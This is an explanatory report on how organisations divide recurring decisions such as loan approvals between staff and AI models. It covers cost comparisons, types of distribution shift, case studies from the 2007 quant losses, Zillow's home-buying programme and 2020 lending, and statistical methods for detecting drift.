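# Reallocating tasks between people and AI when conditions change

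## How work is divided between people and AI, and what can upset the division

Many organisations use AI systems for decisions that recur thousands of times a month, such as whether to grant a loan or pay an insurance claim. Managers usually divide the work between the system and people before the system goes live, based on its results on past data. In consumer lending the AI's share can be very large. Upstart (2026), a US company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of the loans made through it in the second quarter of 2026 required no human involvement on its side, compared with 92% a year earlier. The figure counts only loans that went ahead, so it excludes refused applications, and for car and home loans it covers only the steps up to approval.

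An imaginary lender can illustrate the vocabulary. It receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. The lender used data on past loans and their repayment to build a statistical model that predicts each applicant's probability of default. The model decides 9,000 applications alone. Staff called underwriters decide the other 1,000, nearly all from self-employed people with irregular incomes.

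For every application, the model also produces a risk score, which estimates how likely its decision is to be wrong. An applicant who will almost certainly default has a high probability of default but a low risk score, because the decision is easy. Sending a case from the model to an underwriter is called escalation, and it happens when the risk score reaches the escalation threshold. The arrangement depends on calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model gives a thousand decisions a risk score of 5%, about fifty of them should turn out wrong. The lender can check this only after a label delay, the time until the true outcome of a case is known, because a borrower may pay for a year before stopping.

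The lender has a fixed allocation if it keeps its nine-to-one split whatever happens, and an adaptive allocation if it changes the split according to the measured reliability, workload or cost of the people and the AI.

### Who should do what

The economic rule is to give each task to whoever does it at the lower total cost. For the lender, the cost of one decision is

handling + checking + delay + (error rate × cost of an error).

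Handling means wages or computing. Delay covers applicants who go elsewhere while they wait. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $500 on average.

| Application and decider | Handling | Checking | Delay | Error rate | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, model | $1 | $3 | $0 | 6% | $30 | $34 |
| Ordinary, underwriter | $30 | $0 | $2 | 4% | $20 | $52 |
| Self-employed, model | $1 | $3 | $0 | 15% | $75 | $79 |
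| Self-employed, underwriter | $30 | $0 | $2 | 6% | $30 | $62 |

The underwriters make fewer mistakes on both kinds of application, but on ordinary ones the improvement isn't worth their wages. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) generalises this rule by giving each performer a risk-adjusted cost C + λR, where C is the direct cost, R the risk of failure, and λ the weight the organisation puts on risk. For an AI system, C includes a share of the training cost, and R is a weighted sum of reliability, compliance and reputational risk. In the paper's basic model, a task goes entirely to the performer with the lowest risk-adjusted cost. Splitting a single task makes sense only if these costs tie or a requirement, such as a minimum human share, forces it. The lender's mixed arrangement fits the model because ordinary and self-employed applications are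 in effect two tasks.

The lender often can't buy more of its underwriters' time, although the table assumes it always can, at $30 a file. Suppose the lender also takes mortgage applications, each needing as much time as a self-employed file, and that an underwriter saves $40 on each compared with the model. If there are only enough underwriters for one of the two queues, every self-employed file they take leaves a mortgage application to the model. By the table's figures, a self-employed file costs $62 with an underwriter and $79 with the model. Adding the forgone $40 raises the underwriter's cost to $102, so the model should handle the self-employed files while the underwriters handle the mortgage applications.

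Under comparative advantage, each task goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which people produce 100 units on every task, while an AI system produces 200 on half of the tasks and 10 on the others. Let w be the wage and r the price of computing over the same period. A unit costs w/100 from a person, and r/200 or r/10 from the AI. The AI is therefore cheaper on its strong half if w is above r/2, and people are cheaper on the other half if w is below 10r. When w is between r/2 and 10r, splitting the tasks this way is cheapest. Even if the AI produced 200 on every task, people would be cheaper at any wage below r/2.

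Supervision complicates the comparison because it takes up the time of the people the AI is supposed to relieve. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) prove that in their model an AI tool is worth adopting only if it outperforms the worker at what it does, but that this isn't sufficient. The tool's output per hour of supervision, valued by what is scarce in that job, must also exceed what the worker would have produced in that hour. Say an underwriter can write $15 worth of file summaries in an hour, and a tool under her supervision produces $30 worth. She still shouldn't use the tool if she could spend that hour verifying incomes by telephone and that work is worth $80.

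The cost of checking can also be a reason to leave a step with the AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which a person checks only the last output of an unbroken run of AI steps. Suppose that the lender's AI reads bank statements, calculates income and drafts a decision, and that each check costs $4. Considered alone, the income calculation is cheaper for an underwriter to do, at $3, than for the AI, at $4 for the check and $1 in expected errors. But giving her that step splits the AI's run in two, and each part needs its own check. The total is then $11 ($3 for her work and $8 for two checks), compared with $5 if the AI keeps the whole run ($4 for one check and $1 in expected errors). Likewise, if conditions change and a person takes back one unreliable step from the middle of a run, the lender has to pay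 for an extra check as well as the person's work.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data an AI system was developed on and the data it now receives. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) draws on a standard taxonomy of covariate, prior-probability and concept shift.

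In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. The lender signs a deal with a website for freelancers, and the self-employed go from 10% of applicants to 30%. If each type of applicant still repays at the same rate, and the model and the underwriters are still as accurate on each type, the table above still holds and each file should go where it would have gone last month. However, the underwriters now have 3,000 files to handle instead of 1,000.

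Prior-probability shift is a change in how common each outcome is, here the default rate. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses the name label drift for it, and lists new policies, economic swings and population trends among the forces that move lending data. If defaulters and repayers each look the way they used to, and only their proportions change, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

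new odds of default = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)],

where p is the old default rate and q the new one. Shoeibi and colleagues found rates of 15.6% among 2013 loans and 23.3% among 2016 loans in public data from LendingClub, a US lending platform. Those rates multiply everyone's odds by about 1.64, so an applicant whom the model puts at 10% is really at about 15.4%. A lender that approves anyone below 12% would approve her by mistake.

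Their measurements on the LendingClub data look much like this. Models built on the 2013 loans ranked borrowers about equally well in both years. A random defaulter got a higher predicted risk than a random repayer 61–65% of the time on 2013 loans and 62–66% of the time on 2016 loans. The predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. One uniform adjustment cut that error to between 0.5 and 3 points, but it relied on the 2016 outcomes, which no lender would have had at the time. The reason for the higher default rate is unknown, though part of the rise may come from the dataset leaving out loans without a final outcome.

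Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose that tenants earning $5,000 a month used to default at a rate of 8%, and after a jump in rents they default at 16%, while homeowners on the same income repay as before. A change in the overall default rate alone would alter every applicant's probability of default, but it would multiply all the odds by the same factor and keep the ranking. After the jump in rents, the ranking is wrong, and no uniform adjustment can correct it. Modest concept drift is hard to rule out. When Shoeibi and colleagues planted artificial changes in the 2016 data, their tests responded clearly only at the strongest setting, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one of three types of model.

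Changes also differ in timing. A sudden change, such as the end of a government payment holiday, separates two regimes, which are periods when the rules linking inputs to outcomes stay roughly constant. A gradual change, such as the spread of irregular gig income, has no clear dividing date, and each month looks much like the one before. Other changes recur, such as the yearly difference between December and March borrowers. A lender that rebuilds its model around December borrowers will have the wrong model by spring.

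The lender can also cause the change. If the model declines everyone in some trade, the lender stops collecting repayment records for that trade and won't find out when it recovers. Applicants also adapt. Once they learn that steady monthly deposits help, they arrange them, and the deposits become less useful for predicting who will repay.

### When a change makes the division wrong

Return to the ordinary applications, where the model costs $34 a case and an underwriter $52.

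| Situation | Model's error rate | Underwriters' error rate | Cost with model | Cost with underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6% | 4% | $34 | $52 |
| Only the model's errors double | 12% | 4% | $64 | $52 |
| Both rise by 6 points | 12% | 10% | $64 | $82 |
| Both double | 12% | 8% | $64 | $72 |
| Both triple | 18% | 12% | $94 | $92 |

When only the model gets worse, the fixed allocation wastes $12 on each ordinary application, or $108,000 a month over 9,000 of them. When both get worse by the same number of points, the model is exactly as good a choice as before. The lender is losing far more money per application, and moving work to the underwriters would lose it more still. A fall in the AI's accuracy is therefore not enough to justify reallocation. What matters is relative reliability, and the model should keep the work as long as

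model's error rate − underwriters' error rate < (underwriters' other costs − model's other costs) ÷ cost of an error.

Here the right-hand side is ($32 − $4) ÷ $500, or 5.6 percentage points. The last row of the table just exceeds this threshold, because tripling both rates widens the gap from 2 points to 6. If the cost of each wrong decision rose to $1,500, the threshold would fall to about 1.9 points, and the original 2-point gap would be too wide even with no loss of accuracy.

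Banerjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general form: the best allocation stays the same until the ranking of risk-adjusted costs changes, then switches. They also show that a task given wholly to AI can stay there permanently if the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, human costs stay fixed and switching costs are near zero. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) simply assumes that tasks pass from people to AI at most once and never return. That assumption may fit a long period of improving AI, but it fits a shock poorly, because the AI's risk can then jump within weeks. Whether people do any better in a shock has to be tested. An underwriter can call an employer to ask about layoffs, but she also learned her job under the old conditions.

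### Four ways to respond

The lender can leave the division alone, which is right when people and the AI have deteriorated alike, and often when the change will be short. Suppose that hiring and training people to handle 2,000 more ordinary files a month costs $100,000. If moving those files to people saves $12 each, the lender saves $24,000 a month, so the change has to last more than four months to cover the cost.

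It can escalate more of the doubtful cases to the underwriters. An error rate of 12% on 9,000 ordinary applications might consist of 8% on 8,000 of them and 44% on the other 1,000. At 8%, the model costs $44 a case, still less than the underwriters. At 44%, it costs $224. If the underwriters still err on only 4% of those 1,000 files, moving them saves $172,000 a month, compared with $108,000 from moving all 9,000, and needs a ninth of the extra staff time. However, the risk scores have to pick out the right 1,000, which is a matter for the rules on escalating single cases.

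Moving the whole task makes sense when errors have risen everywhere or when the risk scores are no longer trustworthy. Takeover means a person taking control of a whole task from the AI, and redelegation means handing it back later. For the lender, takeover would give the underwriters ten times as many files, so the lender needs to have spare staff or be willing to decide fewer applications.

Finally, the lender can update the AI and keep the division as it is. If defaults have become more common, an updated model would decline more applicants but still decide the same 9,000 files. This keeps the handling cost low and requires no extra underwriters. The lender may correct the model's probabilities or retrain it, which means re-estimating it on newer data. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest trying the correction first when a changed default rate explains most of the error, though they haven't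 tested this guidance. The main obstacle is the label delay, because in the first months after a shock the lender has few finished loans from the new regime to learn from. It may have to move cases to the underwriters first, retrain the model when the outcomes arrive, and return the cases to the AI once the new model performs well enough.

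## How fixed divisions fared in past shocks

The imaginary lender knows its error rates before and after each change. Firms in real shocks knew how much money they were losing, but not how much of the loss came from their models. Heavy borrowing, a shortage of funds or a manager's decision can turn a small forecasting error into a large loss, and moving cases from models to people corrects only the forecasting error.

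### Quantitative funds in August 2007

A quantitative hedge fund uses a computer model to choose what to buy and sell, while its staff build the model and decide how much to borrow. In 2007, many of the funds that traded shares were market-neutral. They bought the shares their models ranked highest and sold short the ones ranked lowest, meaning they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the amounts bought and sold short were equal, a fall in the whole market should have cost such a fund little.

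From Monday, August 6 to Thursday, August 9, 2007, some of the most successful of these funds had record losses. According to press reports quoted in Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by August 8, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

In an earlier paper of the same title, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed that at least one large investor had to raise cash or cut its borrowing quickly, possibly because its lenders demanded it, and sold off a market-neutral portfolio. In their account, other funds held similar portfolios, so the sale pushed down shares they owned and pushed up shares they had sold short. These funds lost money and cut their own positions to limit their borrowing, which moved prices further.

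Borrowing speeds this up. A hypothetical fund has $100 million of its investors' money and $800 million of positions. A 2% loss on the positions costs $16 million, or 16% of the investors' money, leaving $84 million of that money and $784 million of positions. To return to its original ratio of eight to one, the fund must cut its positions to 8 × $84 million = $672 million, which means unloading $112 million of them while the market is already moving against it.

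In the later paper, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios built on five well-known rules for ranking shares, and studied about 805 million trades. They traced one wave of selling to August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another to August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. A simulated short-term trading strategy lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after it. Strategies like the funds' also rebounded strongly on August 10. A lasting change in the relation between the rankings and later returns would not have reversed itself in days, so the models' method of choosing shares probably still worked. The funds' estimates of risk failed, however, and an analysis by Rothman, which Khandani and Lo cite, found that their risk models did not account for the danger that quantitative funds posed to one another.

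The funds saw their losses at once but did not see the cause. Khandani and Lo at first believed that the people directly involved knew what had happened, but later doubted it. Returns to some familiar ranking rules had been falling through July, but that looked like a warning only in hindsight. The funds responded by selling. A manager who overrode the model on August 9 and sold everything would have missed the next day's rebound. Many firms withdrew at once, which made the losses larger for all of them. Borrowing less beforehand would have protected a fund better than having staff review the model's choices. This account rests on simulations and public prices because the funds kept their positions secret, and Khandani and Lo call it speculative.

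### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Shareholders who sued the company allege that it originally divided the work between an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts. A court order reprinted in Zillow Group's (2026) petition to the US Supreme Court summarises their allegations, which are not court findings.

According to the shareholders, Zillow was falling behind its competitors by early 2021 and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Purchasing managers could now add up to 7% to the algorithm's price. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter, which Zillow attributed to better pricing models and strong demand. The project also cut what Zillow paid contractors and the amount of work it gave them. Many contractors declined the work, and unrenovated homes piled up.

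Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In its results for that quarter, the company wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected another $240–265 million of losses in the next quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax. Zillow closed the programme and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of forecasting home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

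If the shareholders are right, the forecasts were only partly to blame. By their account, Zillow had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and faced a write-down of up to $569 million, or about $32,000 a home. Zillow was also planning to sell some 7,000 homes for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The maximum addition of 7% to a $400,000 price is $28,000, so the managers' additions could explain most of the write-down on homes where they added the maximum, and less on others. In that case, Zillow did change its division of work by giving people more influence over the price. But their job was to buy more homes, and using their judgement for that purpose made the overpayment worse.

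Zillow also had problems that no pricing method would have solved. It blamed its home-buying division's disappointing revenue mainly on a lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that a profitable scale would have required too much equity capital.

The backlog probably made the errors harder to see. Zillow learned whether it had overpaid for a home only when it resold it, so every delay in renovation made it wait longer to find out. In the third quarter it was making more than three new price estimates for each one it could check against a sale. In mid-October Zillow paused new purchases but blamed the renovation backlog. Asking prices were an earlier signal than resales. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc reported that many of Zillow's homes were on sale for less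 than Zillow had paid. Zillow announced the closure on November 2.

### Lenders in early 2020

Online lenders to small businesses relied on models far more fully than Zillow did. According to *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025), they based their decisions solely on statistical models that used credit scores, bank statements and other verifiable data. Banks often also used what their staff had learned about a borrower over the years.

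When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, applications on one platform for small-business fintech loans more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality rose. Yet the number of offers fell to less than a tenth of its own peak. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021) estimated that the chance of an offer for an applicant with the same observable characteristics fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. Most lenders had stopped making lending decisions instead of keeping the existing division of work or moving the work to people, and small businesses bore much of the harm.

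The same authors have explained this collapse in two ways. The earlier version, revised in 2022, attributes it mainly to funding. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow the money they lend or sell the loans to investors, and both sources can disappear when existing loans lose value. A typical lender kept lending at its February level and then suddenly stopped, and lenders with the riskiest borrowers tended to stop first. When several lenders considered the same application, the cautious ones kept making offers to applicants whom the less cautious turned down, which the applicant's own risk can't explain.

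In the 2025 version, Ben-David and colleagues attribute the halt in lending to the lenders' models. Loan terms hardly depended on a business's exposure to the pandemic, and lenders did not shift credit towards applicants with high scores. The researchers infer that lenders kept using their old models unchanged until they recognised that the models were inadequate, and then stopped lending.

The unchanged terms are good evidence that nobody had adjusted the models. The halt is weaker evidence that the models had failed, because a lender without money has to stop even if its model is perfect. A better test would examine lenders that stopped despite having plenty of money, and use repayment records to measure how much less accurate the models had become.

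In *Shadow banking in a crisis*, Bao and Huang (2021) use repayment records for personal loans in China. The late-payment rate on online lenders' loans tripled after the COVID-19 outbreak, while the rate for bank loans did not change significantly. However, borrowers who owed both paid the bank first. The online lenders also became more likely to extend credit to new and financially constrained borrowers after the outbreak began. Some of the increase therefore reflects whom the lenders chose to lend to and whom borrowers chose to pay, and only the rest can be evidence that the lenders' models predicted poorly.

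US banks kept lending to small businesses in March 2020. Banks usually receive large deposits in a crisis, so they had money to lend, and their loan officers may not be the only reason the lending continued.

In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, about 35% of banks in Britain said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* puts the sample at 32 banks, so about 11 reported harm. The survey did not measure how large the harm was. Bholat and colleagues think that rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays were the likely causes, and that traditional models needed recalibration too. No bank had come to see machine learning as less important.

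The British government guaranteed 100% of each "Bounce Back" loan to a business. Lenders did not assess whether these borrowers were creditworthy, so for this large group of loans they no longer had to decide who should judge the risk. Some banks used machine learning to process the large number of applications for government-backed loans. A shock can thus give an AI system a new task in the same month that it removes an old one.

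### Human-run and quantitative funds in 2020

Investment funds allow a more direct comparison, because people and models traded through the same shock. Bloomberg's *Human-Run Hedge Funds Trounce Quants in Covid Year* reported that funds run by people had some of their best results in a decade, while many quantitative funds were among the year's biggest losers. Individual funds did not all fit this pattern.

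| Fund | Who chose the investments | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, Coatue and D1 | People | Gains above 35% |
| Caxton | People | 36% gain to November |
| Odey's European fund | People | Loss of almost 30% |
| Lansdowne's flagship fund | People | 23% loss in the first half, then closed |
| High-Flyer's flagship fund (China) | Models | 60% gain to November |
| S&P 500 index with dividends, for comparison | No one | 14% gain to November |

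Renaissance Technologies, one of the largest quantitative managers, told its clients that it had too little protection against falling prices in March. It said its models then "overcompensated", leaving it with too much protection when prices recovered between April and June. An organisation that moves work from AI to people after a bad month similarly risks responding to conditions that have already reversed.

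Many of the human investors who did well held stakes in technology companies and private start-ups, which rose sharply in value that year. Someone who had bought the same stakes in 2019 and then ignored the pandemic would have done well too. Quantitative funds had also been struggling before the pandemic, partly because they had grown so large that their own trading removed the price differences they profited from.

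Rabener and Rogers, in *Hedge Fund Battle*, compared human-run and model-run market-neutral funds, which should depend less on a rising market. The two groups performed about equally well between 2009 and 2020, but the model-run funds had lagged since 2018 and did especially badly in the pandemic. Rabener and Rogers doubted that this was because people had adapted faster, since people have no great record in crashes. Most US mutual funds, for example, did worse than the S&P 500 during the global financial crisis. They attributed the gap instead to the model-run funds' larger bets on cheap shares and against expensive ones, which included Tesla and the big technology companies.

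That explains where the losses came from, but not whether people would have abandoned the bet sooner. The sample can't show this either, because it includes only funds still operating in 2020 (28 run by humans and 22 by models) and leaves out those that had already failed. Such omissions can inflate measured returns. Of two indices of market-neutral funds, the one more affected by them has returned 4.2 percentage points a year more than the other.

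Over longer periods, neither model-run nor human-run funds have clearly done better. Miguel and Chen (2021), in *Do machines beat humans?*, studied US mutual funds from 2000 to 2019, including 270 that left the choice of shares entirely to a mathematical model. Among the best performers, the model-run funds fell back more than twice as much as the human-run ones. Among the worst, there was no significant difference. Miguel and Chen conclude that the machines had less skill, but they also cite a 2006 study by Zhao that found no overall difference in performance. In that study, quantitative funds did better in falling markets and human-run funds did better in rising ones, which is the opposite of the story told about 2020.

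The type of model may matter more than whether a model is used at all. In Larry Cao's interviews in *AI and Big Data* (2020), a State Street manager said that trading programs working from very recent data had done particularly well in the pandemic. The chief scientist of Man AHL, a quantitative manager in London, said that the inputs to its models had stayed within the range seen in training. Comparing inputs with the training range is a useful check for covariate shift, but it would miss concept drift like that which the jump in rents caused for the lender. Man AHL also had a rule that cut its positions when markets became volatile, so its results depended on more than its forecasts.

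### Stock analysts against an AI analyst

Fund returns depend on borrowing, fees and luck as well as forecasting. Stock analysts' forecasts are easier to judge because each one can be compared with what later happened. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained an AI analyst on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, then compared its predictions of share returns with those of human analysts. The AI predicted returns more accurately than most of the analysts. Its advantage was in cases with a large amount of public information to process. People did better when the forecast depended on knowing how a business or an institution works, as with companies in financial distress or those whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

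The study compares kinds of company rather than the months before and after a shock, but it is relevant to shocks because a recession pushes more companies into distress. If people remain better than AI at judging distressed companies, a firm should keep sending those companies to people and expect a longer queue. People may lose that advantage if the recession also changes which distressed companies survive.

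Cao and colleagues also found that adding human forecasts to the AI's improved accuracy and substantially reduced extreme errors. A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose that a person and an AI are each right on average, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged forecast's error is then

σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

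If the human's and the AI's forecast errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, each makes an error larger than 2σ about 4.6% of the time. The average of their forecasts has an error that large only 1.3% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 4.0%, so the second forecast adds little protection. A shock that neither has seen before could push the correlation up, because both would then be wrong in the same direction. A firm that relies on a human second opinion to catch the AI's worst mistakes could therefore lose much of that protection during such a shock.

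People can improve decisions on average and still make some of them worse. *The Value of Man in AI Man* finds that small-business loan officers who depart from an AI's recommendations add to profit on average, but the gains vary, with a standard deviation of about 6%. If the average gain were 1% and gains were normally distributed, the officers would reduce profit in about 43% of cases.

### Earnings forecasts through two reforms

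*Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) is the largest comparison, and the only one here that follows people and machines through policy changes. It covers 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024. Whenever a human analyst forecast a company's annual earnings per share, a model for that country forecast the same company's earnings on the same day, using data available before then. The models ranged from simple regressions to small neural networks and used only numerical data, including more than 200 facts about each company and 28 economic indicators.

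Ye scores each pair by

(machine's error − analyst's error) ÷ the larger of the two,

ignoring the signs of the errors. If a company earns $3.00 a share, and the analyst forecast $2.90 and the machine $3.25, the score is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ 0.25 = 0.6 in the analyst's favour. A simpler measure counts how often each side comes closer. In the United States, the analysts won about 85–90% of the time.

Ye's result may differ from that of Cao and colleagues, whose AI beat most analysts, because the studies tested different forecasts. Cao and colleagues tested predictions of share returns, while Ye tested predictions of earnings less than a year ahead, which analysts can ask the company's managers about. Cao and colleagues' AI also used written disclosures, which Ye's machines did not have. A firm deciding whether people or AI should make its forecasts would therefore need to test the kinds of forecasts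 it uses.

The first reform was MiFID II, a set of European rules that took effect in 2018. It made asset managers pay for research separately instead of through trading commissions. Analysts' pay and the number of companies they covered both fell. The share of forecasts in which the machine was more accurate than the analysts rose by 3 percentage points relative to other countries, or by 4 in a version with a longer period and without thinly covered companies. Ye attributes this to analysts having less of the qualitative information that gave them their advantage. Earnings had not become harder to predict from the accounts, so a firm that watched only its AI's error rate could have missed the change.

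The second was the adoption of International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules that countries adopted at different times. The machine's share of wins fell by 19 percentage points, although tidier and more comparable numbers might seem to favour machines. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 33 points. One passage in Ye's draft also contradicts it by listing IFRS among the reforms that reduced the analysts' advantage.

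Ye suggests that clearer accounts gave analysts better material for their judgement, and that people can switch between several pictures of how the economy works while a machine has only one. Outdated training data could also explain the result, because Ye retrained the machines once a year on the previous five years of data. If new accounting rules take effect in January 2018, the training data for a model trained that month includes no data from under those rules. The 2019 model has one year of data under the new rules and four under the old, and the new rules don't cover most of the data until the 2021 model. An average over all the years after adoption can't distinguish a lasting human advantage from a temporary one caused by this delay, which a different training window might have shortened.

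Other results in the study also count against the idea that people are generally better than machines at handling disruption. The analysts' advantage was smaller at companies with large one-off items in their accounts, such as write-downs and restructuring costs, which are common after a shock. An analyst's chance of beating the machine also fell by about half a percentage point a year between 2016 and 2022, whereas in data from 1980 to 2010 the trend had slightly favoured the analysts.

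### How far the older results still apply

Unlike Ye's machines, today's language models can read text. They have probably reduced the part of analysts' advantage that came from earnings calls, news and managers' explanations, much of which exists as text. An analyst's private contacts and local knowledge are harder for an AI system to obtain, and the MiFID II result suggests that people's advantage shrinks when they lose this kind of access. The trend of half a point a year is a poor guide to the future because it describes the gradual improvement of models that work only from numbers.

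Combining people with AI may also help less than it used to. Ye cites an experiment by Fedyk and colleagues (2024) in which the investment preferences of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, correlated about 70% with those of human respondents. Similar preferences don't necessarily mean similar errors, but if a model has learned from the same commentary that its human colleagues read, the two are more likely to be wrong together, and averaging their judgments removes fewer extreme mistakes.

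The parts of these cases that did not depend on forecasting skill remain the most relevant. A more capable pricing model would not have helped Zillow renovate its homes, and an online lender can't lend once its investors have withdrawn, however well its AI assesses applications. The danger of August 2007 could even grow if many firms use the same few language models and sell the same shares for the same reasons.

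Rerunning the old comparisons with a current language model would not be a fair test, because the model's training data cover what happened next. Its forecast as of March 2020, for example, may draw on accounts of the recovery. A fair test needs a shock that came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The US tariff announcements of April 2025 can serve for a model with an earlier cutoff, as long as it can't look up later news.

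## Detecting that conditions have changed

Before most of Zillow's homes had been resold, their asking prices showed that the company had overpaid. Other organisations that use AI also have some early signals, and later ones that measure the outcomes they care about. Detection delay is the time between a change in conditions and the alarm that reports it. If the alarm relies on outcomes, the detection delay includes the wait for each outcome to be known (the label delay) and the time needed to collect enough outcomes to tell a change from bad luck.

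### What to watch

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Immediately | A new mix of cases | Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
| The model's decisions and risk scores | Immediately | A shift towards cases with high risk scores | Errors on cases with low risk scores |
| Human overrides | Hours to days | Growing disagreement between people and the model | Cases that people never see, and mistakes they share with the model |
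| True outcomes | Days to years | Any change in the error rate | Cases without an outcome, such as declined loans |

The label delay depends on the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, which customers have to notice and report, and at months to years for insurance claims.

A person overrides the model when they reverse its decision. Data on overrides is available quickly, but the override rate can rise because a manager has told staff to be stricter, or fall because the lender has started escalating easier cases. It helps to compare override rates only among cases with similar risk scores.

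### Comparing inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same source. In the usual set-up, which *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes, the user measures the difference between a reference window of old cases and a window of recent ones, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. For income, the measure could be the largest gap between the two windows in the share of applicants earning less than any given amount.

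Suppose 10% of applicants in a very large reference window are self-employed, compared with 12.5% of the latest 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so a typical test would raise an alarm. But the change is too small to matter much to the lender. With larger windows, even smaller differences would set off the test.

The population stability index (PSI) measures how large the change is. The user sorts cases into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

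(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

The PSI is 0.006 for the rise from 10% to 12.5%. When the deal with the freelancers' website raises the self-employed share to 30%, the PSI is 0.2 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9), or 0.27. Financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov notes that nobody has established how often this rule is wrong. Small samples inflate the PSI. With ten bins and 90 new cases, it averages about 0.1 even if nothing has changed.

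The website deal sets off a PSI alarm, but it gives the lender no reason to trust the model less. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, found a real case of this in hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on data from each later half-year. The patients changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell.

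The jump in rents, by contrast, makes the model wrong about tenants without changing their application forms. The PSI stays at zero, as would any other measure of change in the inputs. Solozobov planted artificial changes in about 590,000 card transactions and monitored the inputs and the model's scores. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs but missed concept drift that did not change them.

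### Counting errors

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses the outcomes of decisions to detect a rise in the error rate. The user chooses a normal error rate and a higher rate that the test should detect quickly, here 5% and 10%. Each error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(10% ÷ 5%) = 0.693 to a running total. Each correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it changes the total by ln(90% ÷ 95%) = −0.054. The total never goes below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, here 5.

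Each error adds 0.693 to the total and each correct decision subtracts 0.054, so about 13 correct decisions cancel one error. While the error rate is 5%, the average change per case is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.017, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 10%, the average change is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.021, and the total reaches the alarm threshold of 5 after roughly 240 cases, or 2.4 days at 100 cases a day. If the lender has to wait a year to learn whether a loan was a mistake, the alarm comes a year and 2.4 days after the change.

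The test is slow to detect changes smaller than the one the user chose. If errors rise only to 7%, the total still falls on average, and an alarm may take a very long time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies the method to a model's calibration. This version can detect stated probabilities that have become too high, too low or too extreme, but the user must again specify how large a departure to look for.

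ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, doesn't need this choice. It keeps a window of recent results and considers many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by too much, it drops the older part and reports a change. In its basic form, "too much" means more than

√[ln(4n ÷ δ) × (1/a + 1/b) ÷ 2],

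where a and b are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their total and δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 cases in each part and δ = 5%, the gap has to exceed 11 percentage points. Practical versions use the variance of the errors to detect smaller gaps. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so the results left in it mostly describe the current regime.

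### Checking every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be used once. If nothing changes, a lender that runs an independent test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that ADWIN has a milder form of this problem, because its guarantee covers one window at a time and false alarms accumulate as the stream grows.

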